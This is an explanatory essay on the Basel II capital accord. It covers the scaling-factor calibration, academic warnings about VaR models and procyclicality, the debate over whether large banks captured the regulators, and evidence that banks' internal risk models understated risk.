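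Under Basel I, a bank with 500 billion of risk-weighted assets needed 40 billion of capital. A 6.8% fall in required capital would release 2.7 billion, and a 15.5% fall would release 6.2 billion. These large sums are shareholders' money that the bank would no longer have to hold, not yearly profits, and its gain would depend on what it did with the money. Many banks also held more capital than the minimum, so a lower requirement would not necessarily lead them to cut their capital by the full amount.

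### Keeping the total unchanged

By 2004 the Basel Committee had weakened its 1999 promise to "at least maintain" overall capital. It now aimed to "broadly maintain the aggregate level" of minimum requirements, while giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced approaches.

These two aims were hard to reconcile. The incentive was a lower capital requirement for banks that moved to the IRB approach. If those banks needed less capital and the total stayed the same, other banks would have to hold more. But none of the 82 large banks from the Committee's member countries expected to use the standardised approach, so the requirement for large banks as a group could stay level only if the Committee made the IRB approach stricter.

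The Committee could adjust capital requirements through a scaling factor, set at 1.06, which raised the risk-weighted assets for all IRB loans by 6%. In the worked example, the factor increases the capital for the loan with a 1% default probability from 7.4 million to 7.8 million. The Committee had introduced it in 2004, mainly to offset a late change to the formula. Earlier drafts had required capital for both expected and unexpected losses, and removing expected losses lowered the requirement. The Committee calculated the factor from QIS-3, which used data from 2002.

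The later studies suggested that 1.06 was too low. The QIS-4 results did not include the factor, but adding 6% to the entire requirement would still have left a fall of about 10%. The QIS-5 results did include the factor. By a rough calculation, the Committee would have needed a factor of at least 1.14 to bring the large banks' requirement back to its Basel I level.

In May 2006 the Basel Committee (2006) announced that it would keep the factor at 1.06. It argued that good economic conditions had lowered the results by an amount it could not measure, and that the data were still uncertain. This was a reasonable argument against choosing a precise new number, but the right factor could have been higher or lower, and the Committee accepted the lower requirement. *Risk* magazine's report, *QIS5 results show US right to worry*, describes an American regulator who felt the results had vindicated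 his caution, and Committee members who insisted that no adjustment was necessary.

The Committee relied on temporary floors to limit any sudden fall in required capital. A bank on the advanced approach had to keep its requirement at or above 90% of the Basel I figure in the first year and 80% in the second. The floors gave supervisors time to find faulty models, but they did not preserve the overall level of capital, since even the first allowed a larger fall than the average in QIS-5. The Committee said it was prepared to keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged, but a permanent floor came only with Basel III, after the crisis.

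American regulators were more cautious. In April 2005 they postponed their draft rule to study the QIS-4 results and suggested that the accord itself might need changes, according to Investment Executive's *More analysis needed on Basel II bank agencies say*. In September they announced a slower timetable, under which no American bank could start before January 2008 and a transition of at least three years would limit how far each bank's requirement could fall, Investment Executive reported. They also kept the leverage ratio.

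The agencies settled the details in July 2007, as the financial crisis was beginning. According to Feig, in *Basel II Agreement Reached, Basel IA Dropped*, banks would calculate their capital under both sets of rules during 2008, and their requirements could then fall by no more than 5% in the first year and 10% by the second. The European Union had moved faster and was already implementing the new standards while the American plans remained uncertain, according to *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks, 2006), a report for the US Congress.

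### Did banks want accuracy or lower capital?

Banks argued that internal models were more accurate, and there is some evidence that they meant it. The IRB approach raised the capital requirement for many risky loans and, in QIS-4, for credit cards. It also didn't save capital for every bank. Among banks in the Committee's member countries that calculated requirements under both the foundation IRB and standardised approaches, only 65% had a lower requirement under foundation IRB. Yet none of the 82 large banks from those countries planned to use the standardised approach.

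That choice has other possible explanations. American regulators offered only the advanced approach, and a large bank might not have wanted to look less sophisticated than its rivals. Banks had also spent years building these systems, and using one set of risk estimates for both lending decisions and regulation made business sense.

But wanting capital requirements to reflect risk more accurately does not explain wanting them to be lower overall. If the Committee had raised the scaling factor to 1.14, a loan with a 1% default probability would still have needed about a third more capital than one with 0.5%. Banks would have kept their existing models and the closer link between capital and risk, and the Committee would have kept its promise to maintain overall capital. ISDA, the derivatives dealers' association, had opposed that promise before anyone had measured how the new approach would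 affect overall capital, so at least that part of the industry wanted lower capital for its own sake.

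## What did academics warn, and why did regulators go ahead?

The Basel Committee asked for comments on its January 2001 draft by the end of May and received more than 250, according to its *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001). Most criticism of Basel II came from banks and other interest groups (Daníelsson, *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, 2003). One reply came from seven researchers, most of them at the London School of Economics, including Hyun Song Shin and Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. They warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) that the proposals could cause the kind of crisis they were meant to prevent.

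The academics approved of tying capital more closely to risk and of stronger supervision. They worried most that banks would calculate their own capital requirements with models that are least reliable in a crisis, and they urged regulators to "reconsider before it is too late."

### When every bank sells at once

A forecast of losses in a market can help cause them if enough banks respond by selling. Daníelsson and colleagues called this kind of risk endogenous, because it comes from the behaviour of the people in the market. Banks' models treated risk as if it came from outside the market, like the weather, which forecasts don't affect.

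Suppose ten banks each hold 100 million of the same bond, and each limits its one-day VaR to 4 million.

1. At first the banks' models put the one-in-a-hundred-day loss at 4% of the bond's value, so every bank is exactly at its limit.
2. Bad news makes the price more volatile and the estimate rises to 5%. Each bank may now hold only 80 million (4 million ÷ 5%), so it sells 20 million.
3. One such sale would hardly move the price. Ten banks are selling 200 million between them, however, and the price drops by, say, 5%. Each bank loses 4 million on the bonds it has kept.
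4. The drop pushes the estimate up to 6%. Each bank now has bonds worth 76 million and may hold only 67 million, so all ten have to sell again.

Every bank has followed its model and cut its risk, and together the banks have caused a loss that the models had estimated at a 1% probability.

The academics gave two real examples. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to get out of those trades. Before the stock market crash of 1987, many investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fall. Daníelsson writes that in the three days before the crash, investors following these strategies needed to sell $12 billion but managed only $4 billion, so they still had the rest to sell on the Monday. In Finance & Development, Avinash Persaud recalled traders telling him during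 the Asian crisis in 1998 that they were selling because of their risk models and had not drastically changed their view of the assets' long-run value.

These episodes show that similar strategies can deepen a fall in prices. They are weaker evidence about the effects of capital rules, which did not cause most of the forced selling. For those effects, the academics relied on simulations by Daníelsson, Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand. In a market without VaR rules, investors with a high tolerance for risk buy when others are selling. In the simulations, a VaR rule limited those buyers too, so prices fell further and trading in some assets could break down.

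Roger Ferguson, vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve's board, replied in 2002 that the Fed's examiners saw banks measuring VaR in very different ways, which made herding unlikely. In a 1994 Basel Committee test, fifteen banks gave widely varying estimates for the same portfolio, which supports his claim. But that variation also makes the models a poor basis for setting capital. And it gives only partial protection against herding, because models that produce different estimates of risk can still all produce higher ones when prices start to swing.

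The argument is stronger for trading than for ordinary lending, because banks can't sell most loans quickly. With loans, the equivalent danger is that all banks cut lending in the same recession.

### Losses beyond the threshold

The academics also objected to VaR as a measure, because it marks the point that losses should rarely pass but does not show how large they are when they do. In their example, a bank with a VaR of $1 million could have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million.

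VaR can also make diversification look harmful. Suppose a bank has two unrelated loans of 10 million, each with a 0.9% chance of total loss. Each loan has a 99% VaR of zero, because its chance of loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.8%, so their combined VaR is 10 million. A bank could exploit the 1% cutoff by taking on risks of rare but very large losses, for example through options, with little change in its capital requirement.

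Many models also assumed that returns follow a bell curve, on which extreme events almost never happen. On that assumption, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, should move by five standard deviations in a day about once in 10,000 years. Daníelsson found about thirty such moves between the late 1920s and 2003. Assets also tend to fall together more than they rise together, so a correlation estimated over all days understates how much a bank can lose on everything at once. This was the objection to the Committee's 1996 decision to let banks use past correlations between types of risk.

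The IRB formula also uses the bell curve, so regulators' control of the formula did not remove the problem. The academics overstated one complaint, though. They said a 99% VaR covers only events that happen about 2.5 times a year, far too often to count as a systemic failure. That is true of a one-day VaR, but the rules required banks to use a ten-day VaR and hold capital of at least three times the result.

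An earlier paper, *The Cost of Conservatism* (Daníelsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998), argued that better methods existed but that the rules could give banks a reason to underestimate VaR as much as possible. *Banks, Internal Models* (Ewerhart, 2002), however, cited recent studies in which banks overstated their market risk to supervisors. Those studies gave regulators a fair reason to doubt that banks would understate their risk, at least until a severe crisis tested the models.

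### Objections to the accord as a whole

The academics' other objections also applied to banks without internal models. Under the standardised approach, capital for a company loan depended on the borrower's credit rating, but only 53% of companies in Germany's DAX-30 share index had one, compared with 94% of those in the S&P 500. The draft also gave weak companies a reason to avoid being rated. A loan of 100 million required 12 million of capital if the company had a very poor rating, but 8 million if it had no rating. Agencies often disagreed about the same company, and their ratings lagged behind events. Hall (2004), in *Basel II*, added that only three agencies mattered and that their record in the Asian crisis was poor.

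On operational risk, the academics said that banks lacked the data to model rare disasters such as a huge fraud. They also doubted that regulators should require capital for it, because one bank's mishap does not normally spread to others. The second objection is weaker, because a bank ruined by fraud still fails to repay the banks that lent to it. The academics suspected that the requirement was meant to make up for the capital that internal models would release.

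The academics called procyclicality, the tendency of a rule to amplify booms and busts, perhaps their most serious objection. Borrowers look safer in a boom, so capital requirements fall and banks can lend more. In a recession, requirements rise just as losses reduce banks' capital. Under the January 2001 draft, a bank with 100 million of loans to companies with a 1% probability of default would have needed 10 million of capital. If a recession doubled that probability to 2%, the requirement would have risen to 15.4 million. A bank that held only the minimum and could not raise the extra 5.4 million would have had to cut these loans by about a third. Under Basel I, the requirement would have stayed at 8 million.

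The academics also warned that supervisors would struggle to check the models. Banks had hired teams of statisticians, and credit risk models were far more complex than those for trading. The academics thought regulators in large rich countries might keep up, but those in poorer countries probably could not.

### Incentives and developing countries

In *Is the New Basel Accord Incentive Compatible?* (2001), Paul Kupiec, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, examined how banks would respond to the new rules. His answer to the title's question, given in the abstract, was "No." In his simple mathematical model, a bank chooses its loans to gain as much as possible from cheap insured deposits, so it would look for any risk that the capital formula missed.

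One such risk was the timing of defaults. Two borrowers can each have a 1% probability of default, although one is likely to fail in a recession and the other at any time. Investors demand more interest from the first, because losses hurt most in a recession. The capital requirement is the same for both, so a bank does better by lending to borrowers like the first, and its losses are then concentrated in recessions. Kupiec also expected risky borrowers to move to banks on the standardised approach, where loans to them needed less capital. Kupiec (2001) warned in *The New Basel Capital Accord*, a companion paper on the draft's calibration, that credit risk could therefore build up in the banks least able to manage it.

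Some of Kupiec's results favored the more complex approaches, which made a bank less likely to fail in his model. The model left out taxes and covered only one period. He also raised a more basic question that his mathematics did not settle. Regulation exists because a bank's failure harms outsiders, but banks design their risk systems to serve their own profits. Kupiec found it "troubling" that the Committee had offered no analysis of how such systems would protect those outsiders.

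Developing countries had a different complaint. Griffith-Jones, Segoviano and Spratt (2004), in *Basel II & CAD3*, told the British Treasury that the accord would make loans to poorer countries more expensive or scarcer, because more of their borrowers have low ratings. They argued that the IRB formula overstated the risk by ignoring international diversification. Between 1985 and 2000, economic growth had an average correlation of 0.44 among rich countries but only 0.02 between rich and developing countries. In their simulation of two loan portfolios of equal size, severe unexpected losses were about 23% higher for the one spread only across rich countries.

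The critics agreed with large banks on this point. Citigroup and the IIF also wanted credit for diversification, which would have moved the rules closer to the full portfolio models that the Committee had refused to accept. The demand conflicts with Daníelsson's warning about correlations, since figures from ordinary years may be a poor guide to a worldwide crisis. Regulators who wanted to satisfy the academics would have had to choose between their conflicting views.

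### What the Committee changed

The Basel Committee made one change that clearly reduced procyclicality. In November 2001, it published a new formula for company loans in *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals*. The table shows the capital needed for a loan of 100 million.

| Probability of default | January 2001 | November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2.3 million | 2.7 million |
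| 1.00% | 10.0 million | 8.0 million |
| 2.00% | 15.4 million | 10.3 million |
| 5.00% | 26.5 million | 14.8 million |
| 10.00% | 38.6 million | 21.0 million |

The new curve was flatter because the Committee now assumed that riskier companies depend less on the state of the economy. If default probabilities doubled from 1% to 2%, the bank in the earlier example would have to cut its loans by about 22% instead of 35%.

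The change also lowered capital for most borrowers, which the academics had not asked for. The Committee said that industry feedback and its own research both supported a lower and flatter curve. Its impact study gave it another reason to act, showing that the January draft would raise large banks' credit requirements by 14% under foundation IRB, which was supposed to offer them a saving. The academics' objection may have helped, but the banks would probably have won this change without it.

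In July 2002, the Basel Committee (2002) added a requirement that IRB banks run stress tests to estimate how far their capital requirements would rise in bad times. Banks would design the tests themselves, and supervisors could use the results to ask for more capital under Pillar 2. Daníelsson replied that this did not address the problem, because a test of one bank leaves out the effect of all banks reacting together.

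The Committee moved further from the academics on operational risk. The academics had said that nobody could model it with the data available. The Committee let advanced banks choose their own method of calculating the charge for it, reduced the planned charge, and dropped the minimum it had proposed for those banks.

### Why regulators went ahead

The Basel Committee's *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (2002) gave several reasons for reform, including that Basel I encouraged regulatory arbitrage and that the largest banks' capital ratios would otherwise mean less and less. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* describes broad agreement among regulators, markets and academics that Basel I's risk categories had made the system less stable, and supervisors knew that delay would mean keeping a failing rule.

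Regulators also saw no better option. The Committee considered two other ways to handle the business cycle. It could give up risk-sensitive capital requirements, or it could write into the rules how far requirements should vary over the cycle, which it thought would "doubtless prove an impossible task". Philippe Jorion, a finance academic who defended the proposals, complained in 2002 that the critics "fail to offer plausible alternatives". This was mostly fair. Daníelsson and colleagues proposed better statistics for extreme losses and longer runs of data, but they deliberately left aside what type of regulation would be best. They discussed adjusting capital to the cycle but admitted that cycles are hard to predict. However, the United States already had a simple safeguard in its leverage ratio, and the Committee could have added one to Basel II without abandoning the rest.

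Supervisors expected other parts of the accord to deal with the remaining problems. The Committee wrote that concerns about the cycle "should not impede" risk-sensitive rules, because banks could plan for higher requirements and supervisors could demand a buffer under Pillar 2. The temporary floors would give it time to correct any errors in the calibration. Andrew Crockett, head of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, pointed out that the requirements were only minimums, and that lending rises and falls with the economy whatever the rules. Daníelsson objected in 2003 that, apart from Ferguson's remarks about bank examiners, the accord's defenders had offered no evidence for such replies. The Banco de España said in a 2004 speech that regulatory capital was usually not the main constraint on leading banks' decisions.

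The documents also show how much the Committee depended on the banks. It called their data and feedback "primary" to its work on the level of capital, and said it borrowed from leading industry practice wherever possible. It rewrote the entry standards for the IRB approach when banks found them too restrictive. It is reasonable to infer that this dependence made the Committee listen more to banks than to academics. A bank could show what a formula would do to its own portfolio, while the academics had simulations and examples from past crashes.

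One could also infer that regulators had put in too much work to turn back, as Lall's first-mover argument implies. The timing gives this some support. On 25 June 2001, less than four weeks after the date on the academics' letter, the Committee announced that it was still strongly committed to the basic design, though it promised to review all comments thoroughly. In December 2003 a speaker from the Federal Reserve Board said that the remaining concerns would not "threaten the basic momentum of the process". But officials would have acted the same way if they simply believed in the design. They were also not unanimous. John Hawke, who headed one of the American bank regulators, said in 2003 that the accord was far more complex than sensible regulation required.

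### The warnings in hindsight

The critics gained a new audience after the crisis began in 2007. In early 2008 Goodhart told Wood, in *Basel II backlash*, that the framework had a "fundamental weakness" because it did not restrain banks' growth in good times and then restricted them severely in bad ones. Persaud observed that banks such as Citibank and UBS were scrambling for capital, although they had plenty a year earlier according to their own models. He also recalled that regulators had dismissed his herding argument as "too theoretical or extreme" when he first published it in 1999.

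Klaas Knot, a Dutch supervisor who chaired the Committee's group on risk modelling, called the critics a "small band of outsiders" and replied that the crisis had happened under the old accord. He was right about the IRB approach, which banks had barely begun to use. But the old accord already included VaR models for trading. The crisis therefore tested the academics' objections to those models, and trading losses later showed how far the models had fallen short.

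The prediction about booms and busts in lending is much harder to test. Jesús Saurina of Spain's central bank explained in 2008 that Basel II would make a recession worse only if capital requirements rose, banks' actual capital followed the requirements, and lending depended on that capital. He had found that capital requirements for mortgages vary almost five times less if banks use default rates averaged over a whole cycle, and Spanish data showed no significant link between banks' spare capital and their lending. After 2007, losses, a shortage of funding and weak demand for loans all reduced lending at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a capital formula.

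One of Kupiec's predictions failed. He had seen little reason for banks to move voluntarily from the standardised approach to IRB, but none of the large banks in QIS-5's main sample planned to stay with the standardised approach. However, he had analysed the January 2001 draft, and the Committee had since made IRB cheaper. His prediction that weak borrowers would move to banks on the standardised approach is still hard to judge. Testing it would require comparing similar loans at both kinds of bank, and the crisis changed lending at both before the new rules were well established.

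## Was Basel II a case of regulatory capture?

Large banks asked for internal models, got them and stood to hold less capital as a result. That makes regulatory capture plausible but does not establish it. Capture means that rules serve the regulated firms at the public's expense because of those firms' influence, and each part of that definition needs its own evidence. *Leveraged Interests* (Pagliari and Young, 2014) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who developed it in 1971 while studying the regulation of trucking.

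### What would count as evidence

Meetings between bankers and regulators are weak evidence of capture, because regulators need information from banks and can listen without giving way. Agreement between them is also weak evidence, since a bank and a regulator may both call Basel I's risk weights crude because that description is accurate.

*When Does Finance Win?* (Commain 2022) sets a stricter test for influence and applies it to 29 issues in Basel III. The rule must have changed between the proposal and the final version, the change must have gone in the direction the lobby wanted, and the lobbying must have caused it. Capture also requires that the change left the public worse off.

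The Committee's decision to drop the w factor, the proposed charge for credit derivatives, comes close to meeting the whole test for capture, because a former Committee member later admitted that the industry had talked regulators into going too far. The flatter formula for company loans, proposed in November 2001, is a much weaker case because others besides banks also objected to the steeper one.

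Harm to the public is the hardest part to show, because nobody can observe the accord that regulators would have written without the banks.

### The case for capture

Lall avoids this problem by judging Basel II against the Committee's own aims. In 1999 the Committee said the new accord should promote safety by at least maintaining overall capital, make competition between banks more equal, and cover risks more comprehensively. Lall argues that it failed on all three. Capital would fall at banks using the advanced approach. Those banks would also gain an advantage over their rivals. In QIS-5, their capital requirement for securitised loans fell by up to 17.3%, while other banks' rose by between 7.7% and 10.2%. Three quarters of the 300 or so banks in an Ernst & Young survey expected the accord to favour the largest institutions. And banks still had to hold little capital against the risks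 of trading and securitisation, which the Committee had set out to cover.

Lall then compares four of the Committee's initial proposals with the industry's requests and the final rules. The proposals concerned borrowers' ratings, credit derivatives, trading losses and securitised loans, and the industry got what it asked for on each.

Lall's comparison leaves out the banks' defeats, such as those over the VaR multiplier and the operational risk charge, so it cannot show how often the banks won. Basel II's failure to meet its capital aim does not prove capture either, because regulators who calibrate a new formula on thin data could lower capital by mistake. But the Committee learned from QIS-5 that capital would fall and still kept its scaling factor at 1.06, so by 2006 a mistake could no longer fully explain the lower capital.

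Claessens, Underhill and Zhang (2006) also blamed large banks, but started with who lost from the accord. Lall summarises this line of work as arguing that the accord was biased against governments, companies and banks with low credit ratings, most of them in developing countries, because big institutions in the Committee's member countries had too much influence. Lall thinks this explanation is promising but incomplete, since it does not explain why small banks in the same rich countries did so badly. It also does not fit the Committee's refusal to give large banks credit for international diversification. That credit would have helped developing countries too, so on that point they lost because the banks had too little influence.

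### Governments as the driving force

Other scholars see states as the main influence on Basel II. The political scientist Duncan Wood argued in 2005 that the Committee's decisions depended most on the United States' ability to get agreements that suited it and its banks. Some former regulators take a similar view. Risk.net's *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators* quotes one as saying that Basel has been "essentially driven by the US interest" since it began. These former regulators were urging the United States to stay active in the Committee, though, which gave them a reason to stress what it had gained.

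Lall replies to Wood that Congress attacked American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage, which doesn't fit the idea of a dominant power pursuing its national interest. This argument is weak, because a government can promote its biggest banks abroad at the expense of its small ones. Lall's other reply, that Basel II helped large international banks whatever their nationality, is better, since large European banks gained too.

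Edward Kane, Ethan Kapstein and Daniel Tarullo start from the idea that diplomacy is a "two-level game", in which negotiators can only reach agreements that enough people in each country will accept. Lall objects that no domestic group had a real chance to reject Basel II, and that it pleased large banks rather than a broad coalition. This objection is mostly convincing for the period up to 2004. After that, American regulators postponed the rules and limited how far capital could fall, so the agreement in Basel did not settle everything.

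### Counting wins and losses

Goldbach tried to measure influence directly. He compared the positions of nine national, transnational and international actors with the final text of Basel II. An actor scored 1 for an item that it supported and that appeared in the accord. It scored −1 if it supported an item that the accord left out, or opposed one that the accord included. These are the results for the three actors that made the most proposals:

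| Actor | Adopted | Rejected | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

Transnational banks lost more often than they won, and US regulators won only as often as they lost, which fits poorly with both Lall's and Wood's accounts. But the count gives every proposal the same weight. Permission to use internal ratings was worth billions of dollars to large banks, while a technical detail might have been worth almost nothing. Lobbyists may also ask for more than they expect to get, which lowers their success rate without reducing their influence. A match between a request and the final text also does not show that the request caused it.

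Goldbach concludes that two kinds of coalition shaped the accord at the same time. National politicians and firms worked together to protect their country's competitive position, while internationally active firms and regulators pushed across borders for common rules. He also qualifies the first-mover argument, arguing that national groups that arrive late can still succeed if they raise enough alarm at home, because the Committee needs unanimity and one worried member can hold up an agreement.

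Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, reached a similarly mixed verdict using archives and interviews with participants in the negotiations. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but did not always influence its decisions, and that their influence sometimes led to stricter rules. Young therefore rejects the "all-or-nothing" view of capture he finds in much of the literature.

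### The leaked positions

The Committee publishes no minutes, so most researchers have had to infer what happened inside it. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used reports in the trade publication Risk.net of the positions national regulators took in the negotiations. Members of working groups or the Committee's staff had probably leaked these positions. The researchers also used parliamentary papers, news articles and Goldbach's data. They recorded 172 positions, 40 of them on Basel II, across eight issues from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. The data cover the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, and on Basel III the European Union as well.

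They then read banks' comments to the Committee and compared each regulator's position with that of its country's largest bank. The table combines their counts.

| Largest bank's position | Regulator objected | No objection | Share objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the proposal more than large banks elsewhere | 28 | 8 | 78% |
| Opposed it as much as large banks elsewhere | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| Did not oppose it | 0 | 53 | 0% |

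No regulator objected to a proposal unless its largest bank did too. But when large banks in every country were equally opposed to a proposal, their regulators still accepted it about nine times in ten. This looks more like regulators each protecting their own largest bank from foreign competitors than a Committee obeying the banking industry as a whole.

Haselmann and colleagues estimate that a regulator was about 30 percentage points more likely to object for each step of opposition from its largest bank (one step for weak opposition, two for strong). The estimate was 45 points on the eight issues where large banks in different countries disagreed, and they found no clear effect on the other issues.

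These estimates use "fixed effects" to remove two misleading patterns. If the German regulator and the largest German bank both object to most proposals, they will often agree even if neither pays any attention to the other. A country fixed effect removes this pattern by comparing the German regulator only with its own usual behaviour. Regulators and banks will also agree if a proposal is so badly drafted that everyone dislikes it. An issue fixed effect removes that shared dislike by comparing regulators with each other on the same proposal. The estimates then show whether a regulator objects unusually often when its country's largest bank is unusually hostile. The method cannot remove a shared reason to object that applies to one country and one proposal, such as a rule that really would damage German lending.

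Small banks' views often resembled those of the largest bank, but they had no such effect once the researchers accounted for the largest bank's position. The result was much the same in countries where small banks held a larger share of the market. Haselmann and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that regulators were protecting national stability, because such regulators should care more about small banks where these matter more. This inference is shaky, because the failure of one giant bank can endanger a country even if small banks together hold more of the market.

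Their other evidence for capture concerns regulators who used to be bankers. The researchers used software to find the sentences about regulation in some 1,400 speeches from 2009 to 2016 and count the positive and negative words in them. Regulators spoke less favourably about regulation when their largest bank opposed the proposals then under discussion. Their tone on unrelated subjects did not change, so a general shift in mood is an unlikely explanation. On issues that divided the large banks, the link was stronger for speakers who had spent more than five years at a large bank, and stronger still for those with more than ten. Across all issues, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. All the speeches date from after Basel II, and they show only what former bankers said in public, which may differ from how they negotiated.

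### What the leaks leave out

The researchers also tracked what happened to each of the 30 proposals and classed 11 as watered down. Two of these were only delayed, two came out much weaker, and on the other seven the Committee dropped the proposal or kept the existing rules. By their figures, all eight issues that divided the large banks were watered down, compared with three of the other 22. At least one classification is doubtful, because the researchers treat capital floors as abandoned, although the final Basel III rules include a floor for banks that use internal models.

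In *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, Hoshi (2023) questions whether weakening a proposal should be called "watering down", since reasonable people disagree about whether a proposal would make banks safer and weakening it may correct an error. He adds that a rule that suits one country's banks may suit another's badly, and that requiring unanimity can protect different kinds of bank from a harmful standard. This is a fair objection to treating every change as damage, but it does little to justify Basel II's generous treatment of securitised loans, which lost large sums in the crisis.

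A more serious problem for Basel II is that the study's list omits the main rule on capital for credit risk, which let banks use their internal ratings. The list's three Basel II entries cover securitisation under the IRB approach, the range of assets that banks could use to reduce their credit risk, and capital for interest rate risk. The study also compares consultation documents with final rules, so it misses anything banks win before a document appears. Koetter (2021), in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, made this criticism of an earlier draft, pointing out that the proposal itself may already reflect talks within and between countries. If Lall is right, large banks were most effective before the proposals appeared.

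Koetter and Hoshi both suggest an innocent reason for regulators and banks to agree. A regulator may learn from the consultation, or discover independently from the same information, that a rule would hurt its country's banks more than anyone had realised. The tables cannot rule that out. This explanation fits less well with the lack of any response to small banks, which also send in comments, and with the stronger effect among former bankers. But former bankers might understand a large bank's problems better.

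The leaks are biased because leakers have their own motives and journalists prefer to report open conflict. When Haselmann and colleagues found no report of a regulator's position, they recorded the regulator as not objecting. If the press was more likely to notice a regulator's objection when a big bank was also complaining, the link between banks' complaints and regulators' objections would look stronger than it was. The researchers call the positions votes, but they acknowledge that the Committee decides without voting. The study is still a working paper, and no journal appears to have published a later version.

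### Do Lall and Young disagree?

Lall and Young disagree less than their language suggests. Lall examines who benefited from a few very important provisions, while Young examines how often lobbying succeeded across many campaigns. Large banks could have lost most of their campaigns and still won the most valuable ones, and Goldbach's count is consistent with that.

Lall and Young draw different conclusions. Lall writes that large banks hijacked the negotiations, and his theory predicts that latecomers will have almost no effect. Young thinks influence depended on circumstances that banks did not fully control. The operational risk charge and the late concessions for small and medium-sized businesses support Young's view.

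Young's claim that influence sometimes made rules stricter is harder to assess. A bank could want stricter international rules if it already faced them at home and its foreign rivals did not. *When Banks Lobby* (2017) supports this idea. It used data on more than 33,000 banks during the negotiation of Basel III and found that banks under tougher national rules were more likely to send comments to the Committee, but it did not measure what they asked for. Haselmann and colleagues read the comments and found no case in which a large bank favoured a new regulation. Any bank that pushed for stricter rules in the Basel III talks was probably not one of the very largest.

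On the evidence so far, capture describes some parts of Basel II reasonably well, but not the accord as a whole. The case is strongest for credit derivatives and securitised loans, where the Committee retreated from its own proposals after the industry complained, and where banks later lost heavily. For internal ratings, the rules clearly moved towards what the banks wanted, but how much lobbying caused this is uncertain because many regulators liked the idea themselves. Whether this harmed the public depends partly on how well the models worked.

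### When influence succeeded

Young found in his 2010 thesis on Basel II that no single advantage was enough for a lobby to succeed. Commain's results for Basel III are similar. Lobbies needed to organise well together, but also needed favourable circumstances that they could not create.

Allies from outside the regulated industry helped the banks. Almost every business depends on credit, so a bank can argue that a rule will hurt its customers, and those customers may say so too. Pagliari and Young found that this support amplifies the influence of financial firms, while opposition from other businesses weakens it. They collected 20,235 responses to 562 consultations in finance and four other sectors. Business groups wrote 89% of the responses on finance. Non-governmental organisations wrote 6%, compared with 14% in agriculture and 10% in energy. Effective opposition to a financial firm is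 therefore most likely to come from another business.

Young's thesis also points to conflict between businesses, which large banks mostly avoided over internal ratings because small banks objected so late. The leaked positions seem to suggest the opposite, since proposals were most likely to fail when large banks in different countries disagreed. The difference lies in whether banks were trying to block a proposal or add one. The Committee required unanimity, so a bank could block a proposal by persuading just one regulator. To add something new to the accord, such as internal ratings, banks had to win over every member, and a powerful rival in any country could have stopped them.

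A rival had to be powerful to counter the large banks' influence. During the Basel III negotiations, small German and French banks supported higher capital requirements for banks with internal models, arguing that the models gave large banks an unfair advantage. The small banks had time to comment on the proposals and a direct commercial interest in the result. But Haselmann and colleagues found no sign that regulators took more notice of small banks on such issues than on others.

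## Did banks' own models understate risk?

Researchers who compared banks' estimates with later losses often found the estimates too low, especially at banks that were short of capital. The 2008 crisis is a poor test of the models banks used for loans. Even in Germany, the IRB approach began only in 2007, so banks had made many of the loans that went bad while Basel I still set the capital requirement. The useful evidence on loans comes from the years just after the crisis. VaR models for trading were already in force when the crisis began, so it was a fair test of them.

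### Trading models in calm and in crisis

A bank's daily loss should exceed an accurate 99% VaR about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these breaches at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe.

| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
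| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The models overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis, when accuracy mattered most. The average for all twelve years was 0.54, which makes them look slightly cautious because it combines the two periods. UBS had 25 breaches in its worst quarter, or about two trading days in every five. Bankers Trust's five breaches in a single quarter of 1998 were an early example of the same failure, though one bank's bad quarter is weak evidence about the others.

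A breach shows that the model was wrong, but not that the bank ran out of capital. The rules required capital of at least three times the ten-day VaR, which is usually about 3.2 times the one-day figure, so the requirement was more than nine times the one-day VaR. Even so, Begley and colleagues estimate that it averaged only 4.1% of these banks' Tier 1 capital in 2008.

### Loans after approval

Loan models are harder to check because few companies default in any one year. One clue is that banks' risk weights fell after supervisors approved their models. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) covers 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which received IRB approval between 2007 and 2010. Approval lowered risk-weighted assets by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5% of total assets. For the average bank, this raised the ratio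 of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

The fall has several possible explanations. Regulators meant the IRB approach to require slightly less capital, and a good model may show that some loans are safer than Basel I assumed. Banks may have switched to safer assets. Or their models may have been too optimistic, whether by mistake or by design. Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to rule out a switch to safer assets by controlling for the types of loan each bank held. But only 148 yearly observations had the necessary data, and the average fall was no longer statistically significant in the fullest version of this test.

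Their evidence on failing banks is more worrying. At banks that had not yet adopted the IRB approach, reported risk rose before they collapsed or needed a rescue, as it should. At failing banks that used the approach, reported risk did not rise, and it fell at those with little capital.

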